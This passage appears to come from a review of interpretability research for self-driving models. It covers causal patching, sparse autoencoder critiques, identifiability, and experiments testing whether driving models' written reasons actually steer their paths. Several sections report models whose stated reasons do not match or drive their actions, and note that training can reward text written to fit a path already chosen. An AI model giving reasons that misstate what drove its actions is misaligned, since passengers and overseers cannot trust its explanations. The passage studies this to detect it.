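Suppose she does this for 100 scenes in which the car braked with a pedestrian in view, and the braking stops in 70 of them. She can conclude that editing these units changes braking in scenes like these. But she can't tell from the average whether the edit would stop the braking in any one scene, because in the other 30 the car may have had another reason to brake, such as a parked van. A passenger who asks about one stop needs the result for that scene.

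Joshi and colleagues classify patching as evidence about interventions and say that counterfactual claims also require a structural causal model. That requirement seems too strict for a question about specified activations in a deterministic network. The engineer changed nothing else in the rerun, so she can say that this edit would have prevented the braking in this case. She cannot yet say that the car would have driven on if the network "had not noticed the pedestrian", because the edited units may also carry other information.

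The result also depends on how she makes the edit. Setting a unit to zero may give it a value it never takes in normal driving, and copying activations can create combinations that no real scene produces. Marginal SHAP has the same problem with its artificial inputs. If an edit is far outside the normal range, the result may reflect the edit more than how the model usually brakes.

### Matching a causal diagram to the network

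Causal abstraction tests a whole account of the decision instead of a single part. Researchers draw a simple causal diagram, match each of its variables to a part of the network, and check whether the diagram and the network respond to interventions in the same way. A diagram for the car might have two variables, "pedestrian" and "red light", and a rule that the car brakes if either is present.

The test swaps activations between scenes. The engineer runs one scene, copies in the part matched to "pedestrian" from another, and compares the output with the diagram's prediction:

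| Scene being run | Scene copied from | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian, green light | Empty street, green light | Drive on |
| Pedestrian, red light | Empty street, green light | Brake, because of the red light |
| Empty street, green light | Empty street, red light | Drive on |

The last swap can reveal a likely mistake. If the part registers any reason to brake, rather than pedestrians in particular, copying it from the red-light scene will make the car brake when the diagram predicts it will drive on.

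Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps that come out as predicted, and a perfect score is 1. Large networks allow too many swaps to try them all, so researchers test a sample. A concept may be spread over many units, so a method called distributed alignment search uses training to find the combination that fits best. A high score shows that the diagram predicts the network's response to the swaps tested, but a different diagram might predict it equally well.

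### Claims that go further than the evidence

Researchers often do not know in advance which concepts to look for, and single units are hard to interpret because many of them respond to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that learns a long list of directions, called features, and rebuilds each set of activations by adding up a few of these features. Another language model can then describe a feature from the examples that activate it.

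Other researchers look for circuits, which *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes as graphs of components that interact causally to produce a behavior. Joshi and colleagues argue that papers using these methods often claim more than their results support. Applied to the braking car, their tables of methods come to this:

| Method | Claim it invites | What the result supports |
|---|---|---|
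| Probe | The model represents pedestrians in this layer | A classifier can read "pedestrian" from this layer |
| Sparse autoencoder | These features are the model's own concepts | A few of these features at a time can rebuild the activations |
| Automatic description | This feature is the model's concept of a pedestrian | The description predicts when the feature is active |
| Editing a circuit | This is the mechanism that makes the car brake | Editing this circuit changed braking in the tested scenes |
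| Steering | The model has a "pedestrian" variable | Pushing activations in this direction changes braking |

They also ran a pilot study of how researchers word their claims. Language models, with some human checking, compared the wording of 186 claims from 50 papers with the methods behind them. Of the claims that the models could score, 53.5% had wording that could suggest a higher level of causal evidence than the method provides. Such wording could mislead readers even when the finding is correct. The study always counted "encodes" as a counterfactual claim, although many researchers use it to mean only that a probe can read something. The figure is 47% without the mismatches that depend on such conventions.

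A more serious problem is that scores for the automatic descriptions do not distinguish trained models from random ones. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) took language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and replaced their learned weights with random numbers. They trained sparse autoencoders on the original and randomized models, sampled 100 features from each autoencoder, and scored how well a description of each feature predicted which words would activate it.

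In many settings, descriptions of features from the randomized models scored about as well as those from the trained ones, especially in the larger models. A randomized network still treats a given word much the same way each time, so one of its features may respond to "trainers" wherever it appears, and can be described accurately even though the network has learned nothing. When the team gave each word a new random code every time it appeared, the scores fell to about chance.

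Features that sparse autoencoders found in the later layers of trained models responded to a wider range of words, which suggests more abstract concepts, but the scores did not reflect this difference. Heap and colleagues do not conclude that sparse autoencoders find nothing in trained models.

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the language model intact and randomized parts of the autoencoder instead. In one version, every feature's direction had to stay close to its random starting point. These autoencoders scored 0.87 for interpretability, against 0.90 for fully trained ones. When the features were used to make targeted edits to the model's output, they scored 0.73 and the fully trained ones 0.72. Success at editing is therefore weak evidence that the autoencoder has found the model's own concepts. With more than 70,000 features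 to choose from, some nearly random direction may be close enough to a useful one.

The same team created artificial activations from 3,200 known features, some much more common than others. Three of the four autoencoder designs recovered only 7–9% of the features, and the best recovered 43%, although all four accounted for 71% of the variation in the activations.

### Several accounts of the same network

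Suppose a driving network has two parts that both register pedestrians, and the car brakes if either is active. Removing one part changes nothing, because the other still works. Copying either part's activity from a scene with a pedestrian into an empty street makes the car brake. Each part is therefore sufficient for braking but not necessary. If two engineers each run the copying test on a different part, both may claim to have found the mechanism.

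This is a problem of identifiability. The answer to a question is identifiable if every account that fits the evidence gives the same answer. Which accounts fit depends on which experiments are possible. Joshi and colleagues give the example of a magnetized iron filing and an ordinary one, which look and weigh the same but can be told apart with a magnet. In the driving network, removing both parts at once would reveal the backup.

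Méloux, Portet and colleagues measured the problem in networks small enough to search thoroughly (*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, 2025). One network had two hidden layers of three units each and computed "exclusive or", which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. A network can compute this from simpler steps in several ways. It could check that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1, or it could check whether only the first is 1 or only the second is.

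The team ran every possible circuit in the network on its own and found 85 that reproduced the behavior perfectly. On average, each circuit had 535.8 consistent interpretations as a series of logical steps. The team also worked in reverse, starting from two candidate algorithms and looking for places in the network that matched them under swaps. They found perfect matches for both algorithms, 159 in total.

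The median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers grew from two units to five. Choosing the simplest interpretation still left more than one candidate. Training a network on several tasks at once reduced the number of interpretations, but not to one. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the team found 3,209 valid circuits in the last few layers alone.

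These are toy networks, and Méloux and colleagues accept that large models may behave differently. But they think anyone who expects the problem to disappear should show why. Larger models show signs of the same problem. *Certified Circuits* (2026) reports that replacing the examples that represent a concept with equivalent ones can produce a substantially different circuit, and cites work in which paraphrasing the prompts had a similar effect.

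The number of accounts matters less if they agree on the question. If hundreds of circuits all implied that the car would not have braked without its pedestrian signal, an engineer could give the passenger that answer without knowing which circuit is right. She would need to narrow the choice to predict what the car will do in situations where the accounts disagree.

Joshi and colleagues recommend collecting data in which concepts vary separately. If every pedestrian in the data stands on a crosswalk, no method can separate the two concepts from that data alone. They also describe a type of autoencoder that provably recovers concepts from pairs of inputs if the differences between the pairs are varied enough. The proof covers which concepts are in the activations, but only an intervention can show whether the model uses them.

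### Edits to driving and robot models

Researchers have recently begun to apply these methods to models that drive. In *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving*, Gagvani, Namikas and colleagues (2026) trained sparse autoencoders on a planner whose inputs are one front camera, the car's recent motion and a route instruction (straight, left or right). Four groups of features tended to be active together, and the most active group matched the route instruction in 98.3% of scenes. Because the planner receives that instruction as an input, the match shows only that the features preserve information the planner was given.

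In another test, they varied the image, the route instruction and the recent motion separately. The image by itself accounted for 14.3% of the variation in the features, and in combination with the other inputs it accounted for another 18.5%. They also edited street images, for example by changing a traffic light or adding a stop sign, and found that particular features responded. When they turned individual features up or down, the planned braking and steering changed steadily with the size of the adjustment.

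Together, these results show that a stop sign can activate a feature and that features can change braking. They do not by themselves show that a stop sign makes the car brake through that feature, since the sign might affect braking through other parts of the network. An engineer could test this by adding the stop sign while holding the feature at the value it had without the sign, then checking whether the extra braking disappears.

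Motzkus and Bernhard (2026), in *Driving the Wrong Way*, studied driving planners that score many possible paths for collision risk, traffic-light compliance and other qualities. They used gradients to pick out features likely to matter, then replaced each with its average value and measured how much each score changed. Suppressing features associated with errors made the planners better at avoiding collisions, obeying traffic lights and staying on the drivable area, without retraining. This is good evidence that the features affect the planner's choices, but weaker evidence that people have named them correctly, because a feature with the wrong name could produce the same improvement.

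Researchers have run similar experiments on models used in robots. *Mechanistic interpretability for steering vision-language-action models* (2025) finds concepts in models that control robots, but notes that finding them does not prove they affect behavior. It therefore intervenes on groups of units associated with words such as "fast", "up" and "careful" while the robot is running. *What do VLM-Based Vision-Language Navigation Models Rely on* (2026) combines such internal edits with changes to the inputs of robot navigation models.

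### Judging interpretability by its practical use

If suppressing a feature prevents collisions, an engineer may not care whether that feature is the only correct description of what the planner computes. Joshi and colleagues report that Neel Nanda and colleagues defended a similar view in 2025. Nanda's group proposed that researchers choose test tasks where success would bring them closer to a real goal, and judge methods by their results on those tasks rather than by how well they reconstruct or describe activations.

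Joshi and colleagues reply that success on a test task matters only if it carries over to other situations. They cite edits to a model's knowledge that failed when someone paraphrased the question, steering that became unreliable on unfamiliar inputs, and probes that failed on new kinds of data. In their view, identifiability helps researchers predict such failures because it specifies which assumptions a method depends on. For example, a feature that an engineer identified only from scenes with crosswalks might not respond to a child between two parked cars.

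This is a good reason to ask for more than one successful test, but practical testing is still useful. The assumptions behind an identifiability proof also need checking, and varied road tests may be the best way to check them. When repairing a planner, it may be enough to show that the repair works across many kinds of scene.

Editing a feature can improve a model's behavior even when the explanation of that feature is wrong. If a car's display shows that it braked for a pedestrian, but the feature involved responds to crosswalks, the passenger learns something false. This is true even if editing the feature makes the car safer. Méloux and colleagues describe a related dispute over edits that may activate pathways a network does not normally use. Critics said the resulting explanations misrepresented the mechanism, and defenders replied in part that the explanations still let people predict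 and control the model. Both sides could be right, since controlling a model and explaining its past decision are different goals.

### Models with readable variables

Developers can make readable variables part of a model's decision instead of searching for them in a finished network. In 2019, Cynthia Rudin argued that people should use interpretable models for high-stakes decisions instead of explaining opaque ones after the fact. Leonelli (2026), in *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation*, summarizes the argument that post-hoc explanations are unstable and often unfaithful, and that they give no formal guarantee of accountability.

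Leonelli accepts these criticisms but thinks that large language models have removed the choice in many fields, since nobody can replace one with a decision tree. That is true of tasks that require understanding free text or speech, but a bank that scores applicants on a few dozen numbers can still choose a decision tree.

Leonelli proposes limiting what the language model does. In an example about welfare benefits, a language model extracts facts such as income and residency from an application. A Bayesian network, which is a diagram of variables linked by stated probabilities, then works out whether the applicant is eligible. An applicant could challenge a particular link in the diagram. But the network can calculate correctly from an income that the language model misread. It checks the facts for consistency, but a plausible error could still pass. Leonelli calls the translation from text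 to variables unsolved, and no experiment has yet tested the proposal.

Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, built readable variables into a language model with 8 billion parameters, called Steerling-8B. Their method has four main steps:

1. Software extracts tags from millions of documents and reduces them to more than 33,000 concepts.
2. A trained annotator labels over a trillion tokens (words or parts of words) of text with these concepts.
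3. The language model learns to predict the concepts as well as the missing text.
4. A concept layer between the main network and the output turns the network's result into a sum of contributions, from which the model computes a score for each possible token.

Suppose a driving model used the same design, and its score for "brake" was 2.9, made up of 2.0 from "pedestrian", 0.5 from "red light" and 0.4 from everything without a label. The sum is exact, so removing the pedestrian contribution would lower the score to 0.9. SHAP values also add up to the output, but these contributions are steps in the model's own computation.

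Steerling-8B's design also helps with missing inputs. The model learns by filling in hidden tokens, so hiding a word to measure its influence should produce a less artificial input than the mixtures SHAP creates.

On average, Steerling-8B scored within about 10% of comparable open models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computation. This gap reflects both the difference in computation and any harm from the concept layer, so it does not measure how much interpretability reduces performance. Madsen and colleagues provide a better comparison by training families of models with and without the layer, across a thousandfold range of computation. The layer made performance slightly worse, but the difference did not grow with scale. Larger models also predicted the concepts more accurately and passed more of their predictions through them.

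The concepts in Steerling-8B cause its output in the sense of intervention, because the scores depend on them by design and engineers can strengthen or suppress each one to change the text. Three limits remain. Part of each prediction bypasses the named concepts. The main network determines how active each concept is, and it is as opaque as any other network. A concept's name is only as accurate as the labels and training behind it, a weakness shared by the planner that Kenny and colleagues tested. If "pedestrian" also responds to crosswalks, the figure for its contribution will be exact but will still mislead the reader about what the model detected.

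Many driving models already produce a written reason before they choose a path. *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (2026) tests whether changing that reason changes the path.

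## Whether a driving model's stated reasons steer the car

When a model writes "pedestrian ahead" before it plans a path, the sentence may help make the car brake. This is the text claim from the first section, and researchers can test it by changing the sentence and letting the model finish its plan. Gabriel Manalu and colleagues at KAIST, a South Korean university, did this with four models in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*. To interpret their results, we need to know how these models connect the text to the path.

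### From camera images to a path

A driving vision-language-action model takes camera images, writes text about the scene and outputs a path for the car. In *Alpamayo-R1* (2025), the chip company NVIDIA describes one such model, which works in three steps:

1. An encoder converts images from several cameras, along with the car's recent motion, into tokens that a language model can process.
2. The language model writes a short reason, such as "slow down because a pedestrian is entering the crosswalk".
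3. A separate module, called the action expert, turns the language model's output into a smooth path. The path gives the car's position and heading at 64 points, a tenth of a second apart.

The model writes its reason before it computes the path, so the text can influence the path. But the images and the recent motion are still available when the model computes the path, so the text may make no difference. In Manalu and colleagues' notation, the model draws its reason c from p(c | x) and its path a from p(a | c, x), where x stands for the images, the motion and any written instructions. If p(a | c, x) is the same for every c, the text has no effect on the path.

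The text and the path could still agree every time. Suppose that whenever its cameras show a pedestrian, a model writes "pedestrian ahead" and brakes, but doesn't use the sentence in deciding to brake. The sentence would predict the braking perfectly, but deleting it wouldn't affect the braking, because the images cause both. In the same way, crosswalks accounted for both the pedestrians and the braking in the first section's toy example.

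Models also differ in how the text can influence the path. AutoVLA writes its text and then its path as one sequence. In ORION, the planner receives a summary of the language model's internal state instead of the words. Manalu and colleagues left out OmniDrive because its planner does not use the written reasoning.

Early systems chose the action first and explained it afterwards. In *Textual Explanations for Self-Driving Vehicles*, the 2018 paper that distinguished introspective explanations from rationalizations, one network computed the car's acceleration and change of course, and a second network received these values and wrote the explanation. The explanation therefore could not affect the car's driving. The team judged explanations by how closely they matched what human onlookers had written, which is a measure of plausibility. By that measure, linking the two networks' attention generally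 improved the explanations.

The tests on newer driving models come from research on language models. Some researchers edit a model's written reasoning and check whether its answer changes. Others change a cue in the question and check whether the reasoning reflects the change. Manalu and colleagues cite *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen and colleagues, 2025) as an example of the second approach. A driving model's path is harder to compare than a language model's answer because a path can change by any amount.

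### Models trained without the text

Training a model without written reasons is one way to test whether planning needs them. In *More Than Meets the Eye?*, Song, Huai and colleagues (2025) prepared about 50,000 training examples from recordings of human driving. For each example, they gave the language model GPT-4.1 the facts of the scene and the path the driver took, and asked it to explain the path. They then trained several models on versions of this material that left out the written reasoning, the images, or a text description of the car's speed, recent positions and route.

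The planning scores changed little without the reasoning but fell sharply without the description of the car's motion and route. A model that received only this description, with no images and no written reasoning, planned at least as well as the complete one. Song and colleagues also tried reinforcement learning, in which a model produces several outputs and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. They rewarded accurate paths and a format that included reasoning, but the reasoning still had little effect on the planning.

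Their conclusion, the reasoning-planning decoupling hypothesis, is that current training produces written reasoning as a by-product, while the planning depends mainly on the car's motion and route. If so, the motion is a shortcut of the kind that causes causal confusion in other driving networks.

The experiment shows that a model can learn to score well without writing reasons. But, as Manalu and colleagues object, it does not show that a model that writes reasons ignores them. Such a model may still rely on its reasons, even if a model without them scores just as well.

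Song and colleagues also propose testing finished models by slightly altering the car's reported speed or past positions and measuring how much worse the plan becomes. A much worse plan would show that the model relies heavily on those figures. Some reliance is reasonable, since a car's stopping distance depends on its speed. The test does not measure whether the text also affects the plan.

Other results also suggest that good planning does not require text. KE:SAI's *Learning to Drive in a Day* (2026) describes a camera-only model with 68 million parameters that outperforms Alpamayo 1 and 1.5 in a simulator, although Alpamayo 1.5 has about 10 billion. However, NVIDIA reports that Alpamayo-R1 planned up to 12% more accurately in difficult cases than a version that produced only a path. Both results could hold even if the written reasons never affect the driving, because learning to write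 about pedestrians may help a model extract useful information from its images.

### Editing the reason

Manalu and colleagues kept each model fixed and edited the text it had written, in five ways:

- Delete: remove the text.
- Filler: replace the text with meaningless punctuation of the same length.
- Swap: insert the decision from another scene.
- Rewrite: have a language model change the decision, for example from nudging left around a stopped truck to nudging right.
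- Negate: use a fixed template to reverse the decision, for example from stopping for a pedestrian to driving on because the way is clear.

After each edit, the model computed a new path, and the team measured the average distance between this path and the one based on the original text. But a change of wording can move the path even if the meaning stays the same. The team therefore also paraphrased each reason and subtracted the result:

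effect of an edit = distance the path moves after the edit − distance it moves after a paraphrase

If a rewrite moves the path by 0.8 meters and a paraphrase moves it by 0.2, the effect is 0.6 meters. For comparison, blanking out the cameras moved the paths by 2.4 to 3.3 meters on average. The table gives each edit's effect as a percentage of the effect of blanking the cameras. DriveLM is a set of 799 scenes, and PhysicalAI-AV is a set of 349 recorded driving events.

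| Model and data | Delete | Filler | Swap | Rewrite | Negate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA, DriveLM | 19 | 17 | 1 | 8 | 1 |
| ORION, DriveLM | 7 | 8 | 1 | −1 | 4 |
| AutoVLA, PhysicalAI-AV | 26 | 17 | 4 | 10 | 1 |
| Alpamayo-R1, PhysicalAI-AV | 7 | 1 | 2 | 15 | 3 |
| Alpamayo-1.5, PhysicalAI-AV | 0 | 3 | 14 | 19 | 18 |

The presence of text affects AutoVLA and ORION more than its meaning does. Changing the decision in ORION's text moved its path slightly less than a paraphrase that kept the meaning. AutoVLA's path moved most when its text was missing, but this may only be because its training rarely included examples without a reason.

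Alpamayo-1.5 gave nearly the opposite result. Changing the meaning of its text clearly affected the path, and the rewrite had the largest effect, at 19.46% of that of blanking the cameras. But deleting the text moved the path hardly any further than paraphrasing it. A wrong reason can therefore change the path, even though the model plans much the same path with no reason at all. This may be because the text normally repeats information that the model already takes from the images when it plans the path.

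Manalu and colleagues call this coupling weak, but that judgment depends partly on their comparison with blanking every camera, which is a drastic change. Rewriting the stated reason moved Alpamayo-1.5's path by an average of 0.64 meters overall and 2.09 meters at its end point, which could be enough to put a car on the wrong side of an obstacle. These distances also leave out direction, so if a rewritten reason called for a nudge to the right, the path may have moved 0.64 meters in another direction.

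The effect of negating a decision rose from 3% in Alpamayo-R1 to 18% in Alpamayo-1.5, possibly because additional reinforcement learning made the path depend more on the meaning of the text. Manalu and colleagues say this training is the only difference between the two models, which share an architecture. But NVIDIA describes Alpamayo-1.5 as using Cosmos-Reason2 for its language model, while the Alpamayo-R1 paper names the earlier Cosmos-Reason, so the training may not be the only difference.

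The team also tested whether the stated reasons depend on the scene. They used image-editing software to remove the object each reason named, such as a stopped truck, from the camera frames, along with its shadows and reflections. Then they ran the model again and let it write a new reason. They did this for 157 objects named by Alpamayo-1.5, 164 by Alpamayo-R1 and 104 by AutoVLA.

None of the new reasons described the removed object as still present, which is good evidence that the objects the models name depend on what the cameras show. But the new path did not always match the new reason. In one scene, Alpamayo-1.5's stated reason was first to nudge right because of a stopped truck. With the truck removed, the stated reason changed to nudging left because of another vehicle, but the path stayed about the same.

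### Matching the action without steering it

Manalu and colleagues also compared the models' unedited reasons with their paths. For scenes in which a model stated that it would go left or right, they checked which side the path ended on. AutoVLA's path agreed with the stated direction in 187 of 202 DriveLM scenes, or 93%, and in 66 of 74 PhysicalAI-AV scenes. Alpamayo-1.5's path agreed in only 71 of 155 scenes, or 46%, and Alpamayo-R1's in 59 of 121.

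AutoVLA's text matches its actions very well, even though changing the text's meaning has little effect on them. The model also receives driving instructions, so when instructed to turn left, it can write "turn left" and plan a left turn without using its own sentence to plan the turn. An engineer who checked only whether the text matched the path would wrongly conclude that the text steers the car.

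Alpamayo-1.5's text has a moderate effect on the path, but by this measure the direction stated in the text predicts where the path ends no better than chance. Text can affect an action without describing it. For example, a sentence about nudging left might make the car slow down, while the images determine which side of the lane it uses.

However, the end point may be a poor measure of a nudge. Alpamayo's reasons often concern small movements within a lane, such as giving a parked truck more room, and the car may have returned to the middle of the lane by the end of a 6.4-second path. The road may also bend. At 15 meters per second, the car covers 96 meters in 6.4 seconds. If the road curves to the right with a radius of 1,000 meters, staying in the lane takes the car about 4.6 meters to the right of its original line. A half-meter nudge to the left would still leave it about 4 meters to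 the right, so the test would count the stated direction as wrong.

AutoVLA's stated directions probably include more full turns than Alpamayo-1.5's, and full turns are easy to detect from an end point. On DriveLM, AutoVLA's paths to the left and right typically ended 7 meters apart. On PhysicalAI-AV, its output included a direction in 74 scenes, compared with 155 for Alpamayo-1.5, which also suggests that Alpamayo-1.5's directions include smaller movements. The two rates of agreement may therefore describe different maneuvers.

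The Alpamayo result still needs an explanation. For Alpamayo-1.5, the typical end points for "left" and "right" were only 0.01 meters apart, so few of its nudges can have lasted to the end of the path. A fairer test would measure the car's greatest sideways movement relative to its lane. An even better test would give the model a "nudge left" reason and a "nudge right" reason in the same scene, then subtract one path from the other to cancel out the bend in the road.

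### Questions about causes in the scene

A driving model could also write about causes without knowing which objects matter. *CausalDriveBench* (Chembu, Rao and colleagues, 2026) tests this by dividing the objects in a scene into three kinds. Suppose a car drives through an intersection on a green light, with a pedestrian standing by the crosswalk and a van parked at the roadside.

- The green light is active: without it during the last two seconds, the car's present speed, acceleration or heading would be different.
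- The pedestrian is dormant: she has no effect on the car now, but would have one if she did something physically possible within the next half second, such as stepping into the road.
- The van is a distractor: it is easy to see but neither affects the car nor could plausibly do so in that time.

The benchmark has 7,285 questions about 850 street scenes. They cover which objects affect the car, what would happen if the light turned red, and whether the car would still have driven on if the light had been red. The benchmark also has 1,000 counterfactual paths, which show how the car should move after a specified change to the scene.

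A language model drew a causal diagram of each scene, and human reviewers corrected 46% of the diagrams. 90% of the corrections changed an object's causal status, usually because the language model had treated a distractor as a cause. A later check of 365 questions found three errors. But nobody can replay a recorded scene with a different traffic light, so the correct answers and paths are careful judgments about what would have happened. They concern the world claim from the first section, while the edits by Manalu and colleagues concern the text claim.

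Chembu and colleagues tested ten driving models and three general-purpose models that accept images. The general-purpose Cosmos-Reason-2 had the best score, 70.6%, while random guessing would score 45.8%. Four driving models scored below chance, including Alpamayo-1.5 at 36.9%. The scoring software counted answers it couldn't read as wrong, which is apparently why ORION scored zero on the multiple-choice questions. A low score therefore does not always mean poor causal reasoning.

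Across the 13 models, the accuracy of the answers had almost no correlation with the accuracy of the ordinary paths. UniDrive-VLA planned the most accurate paths, with an average error of 0.68 meters, but came seventh on the questions. Good answers are therefore poor evidence of good planning. The comparison is weaker evidence about whether the text steers the car, because text could influence the path in all of these models, and some were better than others at turning a decision into exact positions.

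The counterfactual paths provide a more direct test. Chembu and colleagues asked the models to suppose that something in the scene was different and then give a path. ORION's path stayed essentially the same in 98.7% of cases, and RecogDrive's in 89%. WiseAD responded best, changing its path appropriately in 48.7%.

In this test, the prompt might describe a red light while the cameras show a green one. If the car's path doesn't change, the model has failed to follow the prompt, but it hasn't clearly driven badly, since stopping in traffic because of a false sentence would be dangerous. Any test that inserts false text has the same difficulty. If the path never changes in response to the text, the stated reason isn't steering the car, but if it always does, a single mistake in the text can override what the cameras show.

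### Two results for Alpamayo-1.5

Chembu and colleagues also replaced the models' own reasons with contradictory ones, much as Manalu and colleagues did. Both teams tested Alpamayo-1.5 but reached different conclusions about it.

| | Manalu and colleagues | Chembu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Data | 349 events in the format the Alpamayo models normally use | One scene from nuScenes, a different dataset, in which the car accelerates through a green light |
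| Edits | Three ways of changing the decision, each compared with a paraphrase | Five inserted reasons: a pedestrian approaching, a red light, accelerating, turning left and turning right |
| Measure | Average distance the path moved | Whether the plotted paths spread apart |
| Effect of removing the text | Almost none | None |
| Effect of contradictory text | 14–19% of the effect of blanking the cameras | None, even with the images and the car's motion hidden |

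Both teams found that the model plans about the same path without its text. They disagree only about what happens when the text is wrong.

The choice of scene could explain much of the difference. An average over 349 events can include many in which the text has no effect and some in which it has a large one. When the road is open and the light is green, the images leave little doubt about what to do, so a false reason may have less influence than it would in an ambiguous scene. The nuScenes images may also have affected the result, since the model was built for a different format.

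The measure also matters, because a path that moves by about half a meter on average may look unchanged on a plot covering tens of meters. But the plot's scale can't be the whole explanation, because a model that followed an instruction to brake hard or turn left would produce a visibly different path.

The strangest part of the result is that the five reasons still had no effect when the team hid both the images and the car's motion, which left the text as the only useful information. The action expert may be unable to use text at all, but that would conflict with the effects that Manalu and colleagues measured. Or the inserted text may never have reached the action expert. Manalu and colleagues guarded against this kind of problem by first putting each model's unedited text back through the same procedure.

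The larger experiment by Chembu and colleagues also makes it less likely that the stated reasons have no influence. They classed only 34% of Alpamayo-1.5's paths as unchanged under the counterfactual prompts. This evidence is indirect because the prompts were instructions to the model, not its own reasons, and they sometimes changed the period the path had to cover. Overall, a moderate influence that varies from scene to scene seems the better estimate. Running the same edits and measurements on both datasets would test that estimate.

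In their main discussion, Chembu and colleagues limit the finding to the models and scene they tested. But in their appendix, they describe written reasoning in current driving models as functionally decorative, which is too broad a conclusion to draw from one scene.

### Training the path to follow the text

Developers know that a driving model's written reasoning can disagree with its path. *Latent Chain-of-Thought World Modeling for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Tan, Chitta and colleagues, 2025), written partly by NVIDIA researchers, gives the example of a model that writes "go left" and then turns right. NVIDIA nevertheless presents step-by-step reasoning as a way to establish trust and explain decisions, and has tried to link the reasoning to the path in training.

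The Alpamayo-R1 paper criticizes earlier datasets for giving vague reasons, such as being cautious, and for citing events that had not yet happened when the driver acted. NVIDIA first trained its model on sentences that connect a specific driving decision to evidence visible at the time. It then used reinforcement learning to reward good reasoning and agreement between the reasoning and the car's path. NVIDIA reports that agreement improved by 37%.

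Rewarding a model when its text and path agree does not necessarily make the text steer the car. The model can earn the reward by making the path follow the text, or by learning to write text that fits the path it would have planned anyway. AutoVLA shows that the two can agree closely even when the meaning of the text has little effect on the path. To find out what the training achieved, NVIDIA would need to edit the model's text both before and after training and compare the effects on the path.

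Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, distinguish functional reasoning, which improves the driving, from faithful reasoning. They compared an Alpamayo model on 200 scenes before and after reinforcement learning. The model's paths often improved even where its written reasons did not improve or got worse, so better driving is not a sign that the reasons have become more faithful.

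A strict definition of faithfulness requires all the influence of the images on the path to pass through the text. If someone changed the stated decision from keeping the lane to turning right, the car would have to turn right. That seems too much to ask of a short sentence, because "nudge left" does not specify how many centimeters to move or where a nearby truck ends. A more realistic requirement is that the stated reason has some effect on the path.

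Since it is impractical to intervene on every reason during training, Foutter and colleagues check for consistency instead. Their model writes a description of the scene, a justification and a decision before it plans a path. A second model, called Pinocchio, judges five links:

- whether the description fits the images
- whether the justification fits the description
- whether the decision fits the justification
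- whether the path fits the decision
- whether the path fits the justification

The researchers used Pinocchio's judgments as a reward when training the driving model. On about 20,000 scenes from Germany, all five links were consistent in 61.4% of cases, compared with 43.4% for a version rewarded only for accurate paths. The average path error was slightly higher, at 4.32 meters instead of 4.17. The improvement in consistency may be somewhat overstated, because Pinocchio learned from the judgments of Google's Gemini model, which also judged the final test.

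The team then painted hazards such as fires and falling cyclists into 66 scenes. Their model both recognized the hazard in its reasoning and planned a matching response in 7.6% of them, compared with 4.6% for Alpamayo-1.5. That is about five scenes instead of three, which the team describes as a 1.6-fold improvement. The low success rate of both models is more informative than the difference between them. In one scene, Alpamayo-1.5's stated plan was to yield to the cyclist, but its path steered without slowing down.

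Foutter and colleagues accept that consistency is necessary for faithfulness, as they define it, but does not guarantee it. A model may write five consistent statements yet compute its path another way. The team also tested only the model's planned paths and did not let it drive.

Training for agreement may make a model worse at answering causal questions. Alpamayo-1.5 scored 33.7 percentage points lower on these questions than Cosmos-Reason-2, the general-purpose model Chembu and colleagues paired it with. OpenREAD, whose developers rewarded correct answers separately from accurate paths, scored only 2.3 points lower than its general-purpose counterpart. Chembu and colleagues suggest that rewarding agreement ties a model's reasoning to ordinary driving and makes it worse at unusual questions. They did not retrain any model to test this, and their evidence is a comparison of three models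 that differ in many other ways.

Robotics researchers have tried to make the written reasoning influence the movement. The method in *From Reasoning to Action* (2026) generates several possible movements for the same reasoning and rewards those that match it. Because the reasoning is fixed, the model earns a higher reward by choosing a better movement rather than by writing reasoning that is easier to match. *ARC* (2026) changes the training text so that each action comes with its cause and intended effect, and reports that the part of the model that produces movements then attends much more to the text. But attention is weaker evidence of influence than the result of editing the text, as Kim and Canny's masking test showed.

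Others doubt that sentences suit this reasoning. In *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) review 130 methods and identify a weak connection to action as the main drawback of written reasoning. They note that language describes a trash bin and a stalled car very differently, although a car has to avoid both in the same way. Tan and colleagues replace the sentences with a series of proposed movements and predictions of how other road users would respond. They report faster computation and better paths than with written reasoning. The proposed movements use the same units as the final path, which leaves less room for a mismatch between the reasoning and the path, but they would give a passenger no readable explanation.

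These experiments used older versions of Alpamayo. NVIDIA's *LLM Info* (2026) lists the newer Alpamayo 2 Super, and NVIDIA's *Running AV Reasoning Models Within Onboard Compute and Latency Limits* (2026) introduces a smaller model, Alpamayo 2 Edge, for use inside the car. To help develop Alpamayo 2 Edge, NVIDIA used AlpaJudge, a model that scores the quality of written reasoning. Its scores can serve as rewards. A high score would not show that the path depends on the stated reason, so these models need the same editing tests.

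Alpamayo 2 Edge also writes a reason only when it needs one. During routine driving, it saves computation by planning a path with no text, so if the car hit something then, there might be no stated reason to examine.

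## How crash investigations find the cause of a driving decision

Investigators of two well-known crashes, one involving an Uber test car and the other a Cruise taxi, worked from the cars' records because they had no stated reasons for the cars' decisions. Both cars' software divided driving into stages, such as detecting an object, classifying it, predicting its path and planning a response, and logged each stage's output.

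### The Uber crash in Tempe

On the evening of March 18, 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. An operator sat behind the wheel to take over in an emergency. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the car's decisions in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

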